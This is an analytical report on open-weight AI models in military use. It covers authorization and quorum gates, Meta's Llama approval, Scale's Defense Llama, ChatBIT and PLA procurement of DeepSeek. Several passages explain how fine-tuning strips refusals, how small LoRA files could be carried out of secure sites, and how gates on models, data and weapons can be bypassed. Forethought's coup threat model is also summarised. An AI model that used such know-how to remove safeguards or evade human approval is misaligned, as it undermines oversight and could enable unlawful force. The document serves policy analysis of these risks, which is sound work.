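# Open-weight AI models in military use and the limits of authorization controls

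## What open weights are and what an authorization gate controls

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes the file of trained weights, so that anyone can download and run it. Armed forces and defence researchers in the United States and China have adopted Llama from the American company Meta, gpt-oss from OpenAI, and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Some governments and researchers want the gravest military uses of AI to require the consent of several people, so that no commander can start them alone. Such a rule is fairly easy to enforce when one organisation runs the model as a service on its own machines, but much harder when thousands of people already have a copy.

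### Weights and who holds them

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a short program that does arithmetic with them. Each weight sets how strongly one node of a neural network acts on another. Training runs examples through the network and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights until the outputs improve. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science to which more than 100 experts contributed, but copying the finished weights only requires downloading them.

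With a closed model, the weights stay with the developer or a host the developer has chosen. Users send requests over a network to the host's machines, which run the model and return only the answer. The host can therefore log and filter every request, cut off an account or replace the model. Bengio and colleagues describe a range of arrangements, from models no outsider can access, through chat applications and programming interfaces (some of which let customers adapt the model), to downloadable weights and finally releases that also include the training data and code. Control changes at the point where the weights can be downloaded, because users no longer have to run the model on someone else's machines.

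People often call downloadable models "open source", but the term is usually wrong because most developers withhold the training code and data. An army does not need either to run a model.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. OpenAI had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Sites such as Hugging Face, where most people get their weights, can take down a model's page, which deters casual users, but copies that people have already downloaded keep working.

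### What an operator can do with the file

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. A military staff might use it to teach a general model its own manuals and abbreviations. Fine-tuning can also easily undo refusal, the tendency to decline certain requests that developers train into their models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, cites research in which a small number of harmful examples was enough. An attacker doesn't have to collect these examples, because the model will write them if prompted in the right way. Not every operator has to do this work, since Casper and colleagues point to thousands of open-weight text models that people have already fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Safeguards outside the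 model, such as filters that screen requests and answers, are even easier to remove because the operator can leave them out.

Quantization means storing each weight with fewer bits. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 50 gigabytes at 4 bits. The rounding usually reduces quality somewhat, but it can allow a model to run on one good machine instead of a rack of servers.

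An air-gapped system is a computer or network with no connection to outside networks, which makes it well suited to secret work. Users can copy an open-weight model onto one from a portable drive and run it there for years. The developer receives no logs and cannot patch the model or switch it off. A closed model can also run on an isolated network if the developer agrees to install it there, but a host still holds the weights and can put conditions on their use. A model on an isolated network has access only to the information that somebody brings inside.

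A copy that runs with no outside approval step is an ungated copy. It answers to whoever operates it.

### A licence is a promise

A developer can publish a model's weights and still restrict their use. DeepSeek's custom licence for its trained models forbids any military use, as Legaltech News' *Open Source Licensing* (2025) notes. In clause 5, DeepSeek requires users to follow the listed restrictions and to hold their own users to them. DeepSeek explains in an FAQ that people who release a modified version may choose another licence for it, as long as they keep the same restrictions.

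This chain is complete on paper, but every link depends on someone choosing to comply, and the software that loads the weights never checks the licence. To enforce the military clause against a foreign army, a developer would have to learn of a breach on a machine it cannot see, then find a court whose orders the army obeys. Tse and colleagues also report that people who modify a model and upload it again do not reliably carry over its use restrictions.

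A real lock would be something like encrypted weights that the hardware decrypts only after an authorised party supplies a key. Tse and colleagues consider the idea promising, but nobody has yet demonstrated it on a frontier model.

### Quorum rules and the three places for a gate

An authorization gate is a technical or procedural step that someone must complete before a system will carry out a command. A password is a simple example. Another is a quorum rule, which requires approval from at least *m* of *n* designated people.

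Under a 3-of-5 rule, five officers each hold a digital key, and the system acts on a certain kind of command only when it has valid signatures from three of them. Two officers who conspire cannot authorize a command by themselves. If two are ill or out of contact, the other three can still sign. Any three who object can block a command, since only two possible signatures remain. The rule fails if three officers conspire, or if one person controls the machine that checks the signatures, because that person can delete the check.

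The effect of an authorization gate depends on where the check runs and what it restricts. Suppose an air force uses an AI model to plan drone strikes. It could gate the model, so that the service produces no strike plan until three officers sign. It could instead gate the data and networks the model draws on, so that anyone may ask for a plan but the surveillance feeds and target files stay closed without the signatures. Or it could gate the effectors, which are anything that turns a decision into a physical or digital effect, such as a weapon, a drone or a privileged network account. The drones would then ignore any launch order that lacks three signatures, regardless of who or what wrote the plan.

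A state can put gates on the model, the data and the drones at once. To get around the gate on the model, someone outside the quorum would need another model of similar ability. To get around the gate on the data, they would need another source of the same information, and to get around the gate on the drones, they would need another way to command them or other weapons.

### Soldiers can refuse

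Armies have long carried out most of a general's orders without requiring five signatures. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, gives the fullest answer to why AI should change that. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They observe that even a dictator depends on other people. A coup needs soldiers who will go along with it, and in mature democracies soldiers rarely do. Their reluctance to follow illegal orders works as an unwritten gate, spread across thousands of people, that no leader can remove.

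If autonomous weapons replace soldiers and obey one person, that person could use force without anyone else's cooperation. This would not require automating the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from stepping in.

Forethought describes how a military could buy machines with such an obvious flaw even if there is no plot at the outset. As tension with a rival rises, officials rush to buy AI-controlled robots. The head of state, as the lawful commander-in-chief, insists that the robots follow his orders. The developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict, so the robots will obey some illegal orders.

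The paper accepts that militaries understand command structures and will be cautious, but it replies that wars and crises cut testing short, and that there is another problem more testing would not solve. Military AI today follows instructions and leaves questions of legality to the human operator. A machine that could stop a coup would have to judge for itself that an order was unlawful, and hold to that judgment while a senior officer insisted otherwise. Commanders have understandable reasons not to want such a machine. If they will not have it, people elsewhere in the system need the power to refuse, which quorum rules are meant to give them.

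Forethought suggests two ways to spread control over autonomous weapons. One keeps the existing chain of command and gives each junior officer a small group of weapons, so that a general can direct a large force only through human subordinates. The other lets large groups of weapons act together but requires several people to approve their orders, with more approvals for larger changes of objective and perhaps a court that can veto unlawful orders. Forethought also proposes a remote off-switch, hard-coded so that it does not depend on a neural network behaving well. All of these are gates on effectors. Forethought also suggests a gate on the model, where access to versions without guardrails could require permission from several parties. It does not specify how many approvals to require (3-of-5 is only an illustration) and is unsure which rules would work best. It also wants access to powerful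 AI shared widely, which is a separate remedy with its own difficulties.

The study is about AI that surpasses top human experts, including machines that can fully replace soldiers, and it describes the systems of early 2025 as too limited to help much with a coup. An open-weight model on a server in 2026 is far less capable than a force of robot soldiers, but it shares one property with the machines the study warns about. Once someone has removed its refusals, it will work for its operator on lawful and unlawful tasks alike, and no procurement office had to approve that design.

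### The argument in four premises

Put these pieces together and there is a simple argument against relying on quorum rules for military AI. It has four premises:

1. Copying: anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without another person's consent.
2. Possession: military units have both the weights and the hardware.
3. Capability: open-weight models are good enough for the tasks that the quorum is meant to guard.
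4. Connection: a unit can link its copy to the data, networks and effectors that make those tasks matter.

If all four premises hold, a quorum rule on the closed system does not stop a determined unit or faction. A faction here is a group inside a state or its armed forces that acts without lawful authority from the chain of command. The argument fails if any premise is false. Even if all four are true, the rule might still slow a determined group down or catch careless people.

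*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), states that monitoring, classifiers and user bans all require control over access to the model, and that copies of open weights can run on private systems where nobody is watching. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the spread of risk from released weights as irreversible.

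Possession requires both weights and hardware, and the weights are easy to obtain. More than half of the commercially available foundation models (large general-purpose models) in 2025 were open-weight, according to an OECD text, *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*. But Tse and colleagues stress that running and fine-tuning the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise, and they expect the risk of misuse at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors. A defence ministry is clearly such an actor, but a brigade may not be, and a few officers within a brigade may have to use a smaller or heavily quantized model.

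That choice affects the Capability premise. Capability is usually compared using the capability gap, the time between a closed model's release and that of the first open-weight model to match it on a given measure. AISI found that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI warns against extending the result beyond cyber. The premise requires only that the open model can do the guarded task, even if it doesn't match the best closed model. A lag of several months could matter a great deal for breaking into a well-defended network but hardly at all for drafting a movement order.

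Connection is the premise that depends most on where the gates are. By itself, a language model only turns text into text. To plan a real strike, it needs recent intelligence, and someone or something has to carry out the plan. The connection need not be electronic. An officer can read the plan on a screen and radio the orders to soldiers, who can still refuse.

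## Meta's 2024 approval of Llama for US defense work

On 4 November 2024, Meta announced that US agencies working on defence and national security could use Llama, its family of open-weight language models. This was an exception to Llama's terms, which prohibited military use. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Nick Clegg (2024), Meta's president of global affairs, named 14 companies that would bring the models to government, including the arms makers Lockheed Martin and Anduril and the cloud hosts Amazon and Microsoft. Clegg argued that the world would settle on an open standard for AI with or without the United States, and that an American standard was better than a Chinese one. Reports had appeared days earlier that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool, ChatBIT, on Llama.

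Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security* cites a Bloomberg report that Meta was giving similar access to governments and contractors in the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Meta confirmed this the following year.

### The ban stayed in the text

Anyone who uses Llama 3 agrees, under Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy*, not to use the model, or let others use it, for activities that risk death or injury. The first examples listed are "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", along with anything covered by US arms export rules. Meta's earlier *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* contains the same ban.

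Clegg did not mention the policy, though Gizmodo pointed out at the time that the announcement departed from it. The Llama 3 policy has no exception for US forces, and Meta repeated the military ban in its policy for Llama 4, released in 2025, according to a copy in ScanCode LicenseDB, a public catalogue of software licences. Meta instead gives permission separately. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, it invites government agencies and their partners to write in if the policy prohibits what they want to do, and promises to consider requests case by case.

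Everyone gets the same licence, but Meta waives part of it for users it approves of. This is another reason "open source" is a poor description of Llama. As Fortune (2024) noted, the Linux Foundation's definition of open-source AI requires that anyone be able to reuse and improve the model.

Meta has few ways to find out who ignores the ban. The policy ends with an email address for reporting violations, which helps only if someone notices a violation and reports it.

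### What the contractors did with it

Some uses were mundane. Oracle built a tool on Llama that condenses aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians can diagnose faults faster and return aircraft to service. Lockheed Martin (2024) put Llama into LMText Navigator, an on-premises tool that processes large amounts of text from many sources. More than 40,000 of the company's US employees were already using the tool on the day of the announcement. Lockheed also used Llama to write code, analyse data and improve business processes.

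Scale AI, a company that prepares training data and sells AI systems to government, adapted Llama for uses much closer to combat. Its *Defense Llama* (2024) introduced a version of Llama 3 that it had fine-tuned for planning military or intelligence operations and understanding an adversary's weaknesses. According to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024), Scale had spent the previous year on the model, and officials from combatant commands (the headquarters that run US operations) and other military groups were already using it on classified networks. Much of the work therefore took place before Meta announced its approval. Scale may not have broken the licence, because it describes the model as a collaboration with Meta, which could have agreed privately.

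Scale had to fine-tune the model partly because of Meta's use policy. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that many developers train their models to avoid answers that would violate their policies, and that the risks Meta tried to train out of Llama 2 correspond closely to its list of prohibited uses. Refusal is therefore the only part of the policy built into the downloaded model, and it hindered military users. Dan Tadross, Scale's head of federal delivery and a Marine Corps reservist, told DefenseScoop that an officer running an exercise might ask for help, be told to seek a diplomatic solution, and "slam the laptop closed."

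Scale trained the model on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and Pentagon policy. The company used supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model examples of good answers, and then reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people indicate the kind of response they prefer. Many of the examples followed the intelligence community's style guides because Llama's chatty tone did not inspire confidence.

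Tadross demonstrated Defense Llama to DefenseScoop alongside another commercial model. He asked which munition a planner should select to destroy a hardened structure while limiting damage to a nearby civilian facility. The other model refused, with an apology and a note that the question was outside its scope. Defense Llama gave a long answer that covered the hardness of the target, the distance to the civilian facility, the surroundings and the time available. Asked about Iran's tactics against coalition forces, the other model refused again and Defense Llama produced several paragraphs.

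This was a vendor's demonstration with a handful of prompts. It is good evidence that Scale had removed the refusals, but not that the model gives sound military advice, because any trained planner would already know to consider those factors. The removal matters for authorization controls because Scale did it with Meta's approval, as a routine step in adapting the model, and an unapproved user could do the same. Meta has since forbidden removing safety measures in its Llama 4 policy, but the Llama 3 policy has no such clause.

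Tadross also expected the technology to reduce the number of people at headquarters who compile data, so that fewer people would see more of the data and decide faster. That would save a lot of tedious work, but it would also remove some of the people who learn about an operation early enough to object. Forethought's argument about coups depends on how much leaders need such people.

### More countries and smaller machines

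In September 2025, Meta extended its permission to France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, and to the institutions of NATO and the European Union. In *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, Joel Kaplan (2025), who had by then succeeded Clegg, described a pilot project with the US Army's Combined Arms Support Command that used AI with augmented and virtual reality to speed up routine repairs. Meta was also seeking civilian buyers. Clegg had already described Deloitte bringing Llama to government agencies and nonprofits that work on education, energy and small business.

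Kaplan said Meta was taking "a step-by-step approach to extending access" and would consult the US government before adding more countries. This approach applied only to permission, because the model files were already available to download. A German officer could have downloaded Llama just as easily before September 2025 as after, and an officer in a country that Meta will never approve could have downloaded it too.

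Kaplan argued for Llama on the grounds that governments can download it without sending sensitive data through an outside AI provider, fine-tune it on secret data, host it at various levels of classification and run specialised versions on devices in the field. These capabilities give a defence ministry good reason to want open weights, but they also prevent Meta from supervising what the ministry does with the model.

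### Who could switch off a copy

Meta states in its FAQ that it has no access to what users type into a downloaded model or what the model returns. The user or the user's vendor decides where the model runs and who can see the traffic, and Meta cannot shut the model down.

Someone other than Meta can usually control how Llama is used. Who that is depends on whose machines hold the weights, and Meta's partners offered several arrangements. When an agency uses Llama through the secure clouds of Amazon or Microsoft, the cloud company runs the hardware and can cut off the service. Lockheed runs LMText Navigator on premises, so its own administrators can keep logs and close accounts. IBM supplies Llama to national security agencies in data centres that the agencies manage themselves, so the agencies are in charge. If a soldier carries the model on a device with no network connection, whoever is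 holding the device has the most immediate control.

Meta acquired an indirect connection to one of these systems through Scale AI. Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025) recounts that Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, in a $14 billion deal, and hired Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, as its chief AI officer. A large shareholder can pressure a company's managers, but owning shares does not give it access to a classified network.

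An approved copy of Llama can still be subject to access controls. Scale made Defense Llama from an open-weight model, but it is in effect closed. Scale offers it only in controlled government environments through Donovan, its platform for government users, and officials need credentials to use it. The Pentagon could require three officers to approve certain requests in Donovan, just as it could for a model from any other supplier.

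A quorum rule in Donovan would cover Scale's version of Llama 3, with its military training and whatever data the platform connects to, but not the original, which an officer can download at home. An administrator could also avoid the rule by copying the fine-tuned weights out of Donovan, but would have to get past the security of a classified system. The officer with the public version would start with a model that refuses questions about warfare and was not trained on Scale's examples. The refusals can be removed with little effort, but Defense Llama's connections to other systems would be harder to replace, since Scale sells it for integration into command and control platforms, intelligence analysis tools and decision-support systems.

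### What Meta's permission was worth

The approval mattered most to those who follow licence terms. A large contractor can hardly sell the Pentagon a product whose licence forbids military use, and a government lawyer would object to buying it. After the approval, companies could openly build on Llama for military customers and provide the hosting, fine-tuning and maintenance that a big organisation needs. Llama probably reached many more military users this way than would have found it on their own.

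A faction planning to seize power gains much less from permission, because a use policy is unlikely to deter people prepared to commit treason. They might still benefit from the approval indirectly, because it leaves more officers familiar with the model and more machines set up to run it.

If Meta withdrew its exception for US defence work, its partners would probably stop using Llama for that work, since they have contracts and reputations to protect. But copies of the model files would remain, and Meta could not check whether anyone had obeyed a demand to delete them.

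### Meta's newest models

Meta has partly retreated from open weights. Its first model of 2026, Muse Spark, was closed, which *Life After Llama* describes as a pivot. In October 2026 the company released its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. According to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), they are available only through the company's own API and coding tool. Fried (2026), in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, reports that Meta would not say whether it will open any of the Wonder family. Because Meta hosts these models, it can log requests or close an account.

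But Meta still publishes strong models slightly behind its best. Three days after Muse Wonder, it released the weights of an 816-billion-parameter model, which Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents as the strongest open-weight model from an American developer. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) makes clear that this is the earlier Muse Spark 1.2 under a new name. Meta also supplies software for fine-tuning it. Wang, who now runs Meta's AI work, says the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons. He expects developers in China to use the open model, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026).

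At 8 bits per weight, the model takes up 816 gigabytes, and Meta has it running on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. A brigade could afford that hardware, and perhaps a few officers could too.

Meta has dropped the military ban for one recent model. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026) carries the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard software licence that permits use for any purpose, so any army may use the model without asking Meta for an exception. Its 30 billion weights take up about 15 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so it fits on a good laptop.

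### Copying and possession

The premise that anyone can copy the model holds for Llama itself. It is weaker for the versions that contractors have adapted. To copy Defense Llama, for example, someone would have to break into Scale's platform or already work there.

The evidence that US defense users hold Llama's weights is mixed. Lockheed clearly has the weights and the machines to run them, as do agencies that run Llama in their own data centres. The combatant commands that use Defense Llama get it as a service, so their officers can use the model without having the weights. The versions Kaplan describes for devices in the field would give soldiers the weights, but he says only that governments can do this and names no unit that has. A US military model built on gpt-oss does run on a laptop. A unit that wants Llama itself can run it without going through Scale or getting Meta's approval,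 since the smaller versions run on the chips in ordinary PCs and phones.

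## ChatBIT and other Chinese military research built on Llama

Researchers in China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), used Llama without asking Meta. The best-known result is ChatBIT, a chatbot that answers questions on military subjects. Its makers described it in a Chinese defence journal in mid-2024. It became international news that November, when Reuters covered the paper in Pomfret and Pang's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*.

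### The ChatBIT paper

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, wanted a model to help with open-source intelligence, which is drawn from public material such as news reports and websites. They argue that ordinary language models make up facts too often for military analysts to rely on them. To address this, they fine-tuned LLaMA-13B, a Llama model with 13 billion weights, on about 100,000 dialogue records on military subjects collected from the internet.

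Three of the paper's six authors worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology and one at Minzu University. The other two, Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei, worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. Geng's institute deals with military science information and Li's with new defence technology. The authors credit a grant from the Beijing Natural Science Foundation.

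Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, another fine-tuned version of Llama, which researchers from Berkeley and several other universities had built as a general chatbot. ChatBIT scored higher on all four measures, by 2.39 points on BLEU, 3.21 on ROUGE-1, 2.26 on ROUGE-2 and 1.59 on ROUGE-L.

The ChatBIT researchers also published sample answers, which Cheung (2024) describes in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*. Asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT gave a detailed answer about its work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna answered incorrectly. Another question asked how a weapon's contribution to combat power relates to combat effectiveness, two measures that planners use to evaluate weapons. ChatBIT analysed the question at length, while Vicuna answered superficially. The researchers chose these examples themselves,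 so the examples don't show how often ChatBIT is right.

Accounts differ on which Llama the researchers used. Pomfret and Pang say it was the Llama 2 13B model that Meta released in February 2023, but that can't be correct, because *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) did not introduce the second version until July. Cheung also says the base was Llama 2, but cites the February paper that introduced the first Llama. Profit, a Pakistani business outlet, carried a version of the Reuters story that mentions only "an earlier Llama 13B". The first Llama is more likely, because Zhang and colleagues write "LLaMA-13B", the original model's name and spelling. The difference matters little, since both are 13-billion-weight models from 2023.

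### What the scores measure

BLEU and ROUGE measure how closely a model's text matches a reference answer by counting the words and phrases they share. Papineni (2002) introduced BLEU to grade machine translation, on the principle that a translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. ROUGE does a similar job for summaries. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L measures the length of the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. Zhang and colleagues use a scale on which a perfect match scores 100.

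Neither measure checks whether an answer is true. If the reference answer is "the laboratory is in Adelphi, Maryland", the wrong answer "the laboratory is in Adelphi, Virginia" matches five of the six words and four of the five adjacent pairs, while the correct answer "it sits in the Maryland suburb of Adelphi" matches none of the pairs. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, several of whom helped make Vicuna, consider both measures ineffective for open-ended questions that have no reference answer (*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, 2023).

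ChatBIT's higher scores mean that its wording was closer to the reference answers than Vicuna's was. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ChatBIT gives more accurate and reliable information, but supporting that conclusion would require checking the facts in a large sample of answers.

Language could also explain part of the gain. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, filtered non-English pages out of their main web data and trained on Wikipedia in 20 languages, none of them Chinese. If the researchers tested ChatBIT in Chinese, as they probably did, training on 100,000 Chinese dialogues would have given it an advantage over Vicuna, whatever their subject.

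### Where "90 percent of GPT-4" came from

Pomfret and Pang wrote that ChatBIT outperformed other models that were roughly 90% as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model in 2023. The 90% figure referred to Vicuna, but some readers came away believing that ChatBIT was nearly as good as GPT-4. Tom's Hardware, for example, reported that ChatBIT performed at around 90% of GPT-4's level.

The claim was not really true of Vicuna either. It comes from LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the announcement of the model, which claims 90% of the quality of ChatGPT and Google's Bard. LMSYS had GPT-4 generate questions, selected 80 of them, collected answers from five chatbots, which did not include GPT-4, and had GPT-4 score each answer out of ten. Vicuna's total was 638, or 92% of ChatGPT's 693. The announcement calls this a "fun and non-scientific evaluation".

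Zheng and colleagues later ran a more careful test that did include GPT-4's own answers. Vicuna-13B averaged 6.39 out of 10, against 7.94 for GPT-3.5 and 8.99 for GPT-4. Dividing the scores as LMSYS did would put Vicuna at 71% of GPT-4, though such a ratio means little. Vicuna was noticeably worse than both OpenAI models at reasoning, mathematics and coding, so beating it on word overlap in 2024 was not much of an achievement.

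### Why fine-tuning is so cheap

Citing the ChatBIT paper, Cheung describes low-rank adaptation (LoRA) as a crucial technique in the Chinese work on Llama. LoRA fine-tunes a model without changing most of its weights.

A language model stores its weights in tables called matrices. At each step, the model multiplies a matrix *W* by a list of numbers *x* to get a new list, *Wx*. Ordinary fine-tuning can adjust every number in *W*. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, instead freeze *W* and train a correction to it, which is the product of two much thinner matrices, *B* and *A*:

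output = *Wx* + *BAx*

In LLaMA-13B the lists are 5,120 numbers long, so a typical matrix in the attention part of the model (which relates words to one another) is 5,120 by 5,120 and holds 26,214,400 numbers. The person doing the training chooses the "rank", which sets how thin *B* and *A* are. At rank 8, *B* is 5,120 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 5,120. Each holds 40,960 numbers, so there are 81,920 to train, or about 0.3% of the number in the original matrix. *B* starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until training changes *B*.

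The product *BA* is as big as *W*, but it can only represent fairly simple changes, because each of its rows is a mixture of the same eight rows. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a trained model to a new task needs only simple changes, and their experiments support this. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, LoRA matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning while training up to 10,000 times fewer numbers. The memory needed for training fell by much less, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, because the frozen weights still have to stay in memory.

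The result is also easy to move. Hu and colleagues reduced the file that stores a GPT-3 adaptation from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Adapting two matrices in each of LLaMA-13B's 40 layers at rank 8 would train about 6.6 million numbers, which take up 13 megabytes at 16 bits each. The base model takes up 26 gigabytes, but anyone can download it, so an officer smuggling a military adaptation out of a secure building would only need to take a file the size of a few photographs.

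Fine-tuning is inexpensive even without LoRA. LMSYS fine-tuned Vicuna-13B on 70,000 conversations for about $300, using eight high-end chips for one day. Meta had used 135,000 chip-hours to train the base model, roughly 700 times as many as the fine-tuning took. ChatBIT used a base model of the same size and a similar number of dialogues, so its training probably cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. Collecting and cleaning the dialogues may well have cost more.

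### Radar jamming and simulated armies

Cheung describes two other military projects on Llama, both from state-owned arms makers and both closer to combat than ChatBIT.

The first comes from the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), which builds the country's fighter aircraft. Its researchers used Llama 2 in a simulation of an aircraft jamming enemy radar to defend itself. Llama chose the overall jamming settings, and smaller AI programs adjusted the tactics from moment to moment as the enemy manoeuvred. The researchers trained these smaller programs by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a score called a reward. Adding Llama raised the reward by about 25 to 31 percent, and the programs wasted fewer actions.

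A 25 percent higher reward in the simulation doesn't mean that 25 percent more aircraft would survive. Actual survival would depend on how the researchers awarded points and how closely their simulated radar resembles a real one, whose operators would be trying to defeat the jamming. Chen's South China Morning Post article, *J-20 designer arms electronic warfare drones with generative AI*, probably describes the same study. Chen reports that the model also did better than experienced human experts, and calls the study the first public research to apply a language model directly to weapons. The word "arms" in the title overstates the result of an experiment done in a simulator.

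The second project is from an institute of NORINCO, a maker of tanks and artillery that is under US sanctions. Armies train with computer-generated forces, which are simulated units that manoeuvre and fight without a person controlling each one. These units traditionally follow fixed scripts, so soldiers learn to predict them. The NORINCO researchers explored using models such as Llama 2, including its 70-billion-weight version, to make plans for the units and write more varied behaviour for them. Better simulated opponents might improve the PLA's training, but the models would direct only simulated units, not effectors, and Cheung gives no measured results for this project.

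Police researchers in Yueqing, a city in Zhejiang province, also studied how such models could summarise incident reports and help decide which calls to answer first.

### Meta objects, and the work goes on

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta did not announce any action against the researchers.

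Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that the researchers had achieved much. She called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train most models. The base model was also outdated by then, since Meta had released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and Llama 3.2 in September.

Meta had an obvious interest in playing the story down, and Pineau's comparison is a bit unfair, because fine-tuning always uses far less data than the original training. But there is evidence for the underlying point that a small set of dialogues can quickly teach a model to sound right without teaching it much. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Llama on only about 3,000 conversations. Its conversation score more than doubled, from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, while its score on a broad knowledge test rose only from 35.2% to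 37.3%. ChatBIT's dataset was over 30 times larger and more specialised, so it may have learned more military facts than those results suggest, but BLEU and ROUGE are poor measures of that.

In response, Pentagon spokesman John Supple said that open-source models had both benefits and drawbacks and that the department would keep monitoring what its competitors could do.

Meta's objection does not seem to have deterred the PLA's researchers. In *Artificial Eyes*, a study of Chinese military intelligence for the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) found a patent application that Geng's institute filed in December 2024, six weeks after the objection, with Geng as the first listed inventor. The application proposes fine-tuning a general model to turn English-language websites into Chinese news briefs. It mentions Llama as one possible base, along with several Chinese models, which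 the PLA could use whether or not Meta objected. One of NORINCO's research institutes had already chosen a Chinese model, ChatGLM, for a more ambitious design that would learn from spies' reports and intercepted signals as well as public sources. By early 2025 the PLA was rapidly adopting DeepSeek.

Haver also found PLA researchers planning to use closed models. In June 2024, the Academy of Military Science's War Research Institute filed an application that discusses using GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's interface, to help build a tool for sorting news about political and economic events. OpenAI's terms are no more binding on the PLA than Meta's, but OpenAI runs the model on machines it controls, so it could have closed the account if it had recognised the customer. Meta could only object to the use of Llama, even though the researchers had published their names.

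### From a broken licence to a broken quorum

Cheung calls Meta's restrictions "paper tigers", and the evidence here supports that description. A foreign army's researchers took the model, adapted it for intelligence work and published the result, and the licence did not stop them. This is a very clear example of the Copying premise.

Cheung's further conclusion, that such work is improving China's defence capabilities, is much less certain. Zhang and colleagues did not say whether ChatBIT was in service, and they describe strategic planning and command decisions as uses to explore in the future. Haver examined hundreds of likely references to this kind of AI in Chinese military purchasing records and still found it unclear how far the PLA would use it for intelligence or how well it would work. Researchers rarely publish their army's most sensitive work, so the public papers are probably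 a poor guide to the PLA's best systems.

This research offers almost no support for the Connection premise. ChatBIT was trained on material from the open internet, and there is no sign that anyone linked it to secret intelligence or weapons. The AVIC system comes closest to a model connected to an effector, but its jammer was simulated.

A more basic problem with using ChatBIT as an argument against quorum rules is that nobody involved disobeyed their own commanders. The researchers worked for official institutes, put their names on the paper and published it in a journal run by a military university. They ignored a rule set by an American company that had no power over them. A quorum rule inside the PLA would be the PLA's own, and an officer who evaded it would risk prison. People who ignore a foreign company's terms of use with their employer's approval may still be unwilling to defy their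 own army.

A faction would also need few resources for a project like this. Six authors made a specialised military model from a free download and public data, probably with a modest amount of computing. A group that size could keep the work secret, and it would not need a supplier who might ask questions. But if it copied ChatBIT's method exactly, it would only have a chatbot that can discuss military topics, without access to its own army's plans or anything to command.

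## DeepSeek in Chinese military procurement

The PLA was already looking for Chinese models to buy when Meta objected to ChatBIT in November 2024. In October 2024, a military buyer sought GLM models made by the Beijing company Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, to run on an office network where staff could adapt them. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports this from procurement records that two US House committees cited.

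DeepSeek soon overtook Zhipu. It released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, in January 2025. Haver found the first procurement document naming DeepSeek in February. By late May there were more than 150 references to it in the purchasing records of the PLA and the defence industry, considerably more than to Qwen or ChatGLM. One document can contain several references, so the number of purchases is smaller. DeepSeek's ban on military use did not bind buyers who chose R1, because the company released that model under the MIT licence, which allows any use.

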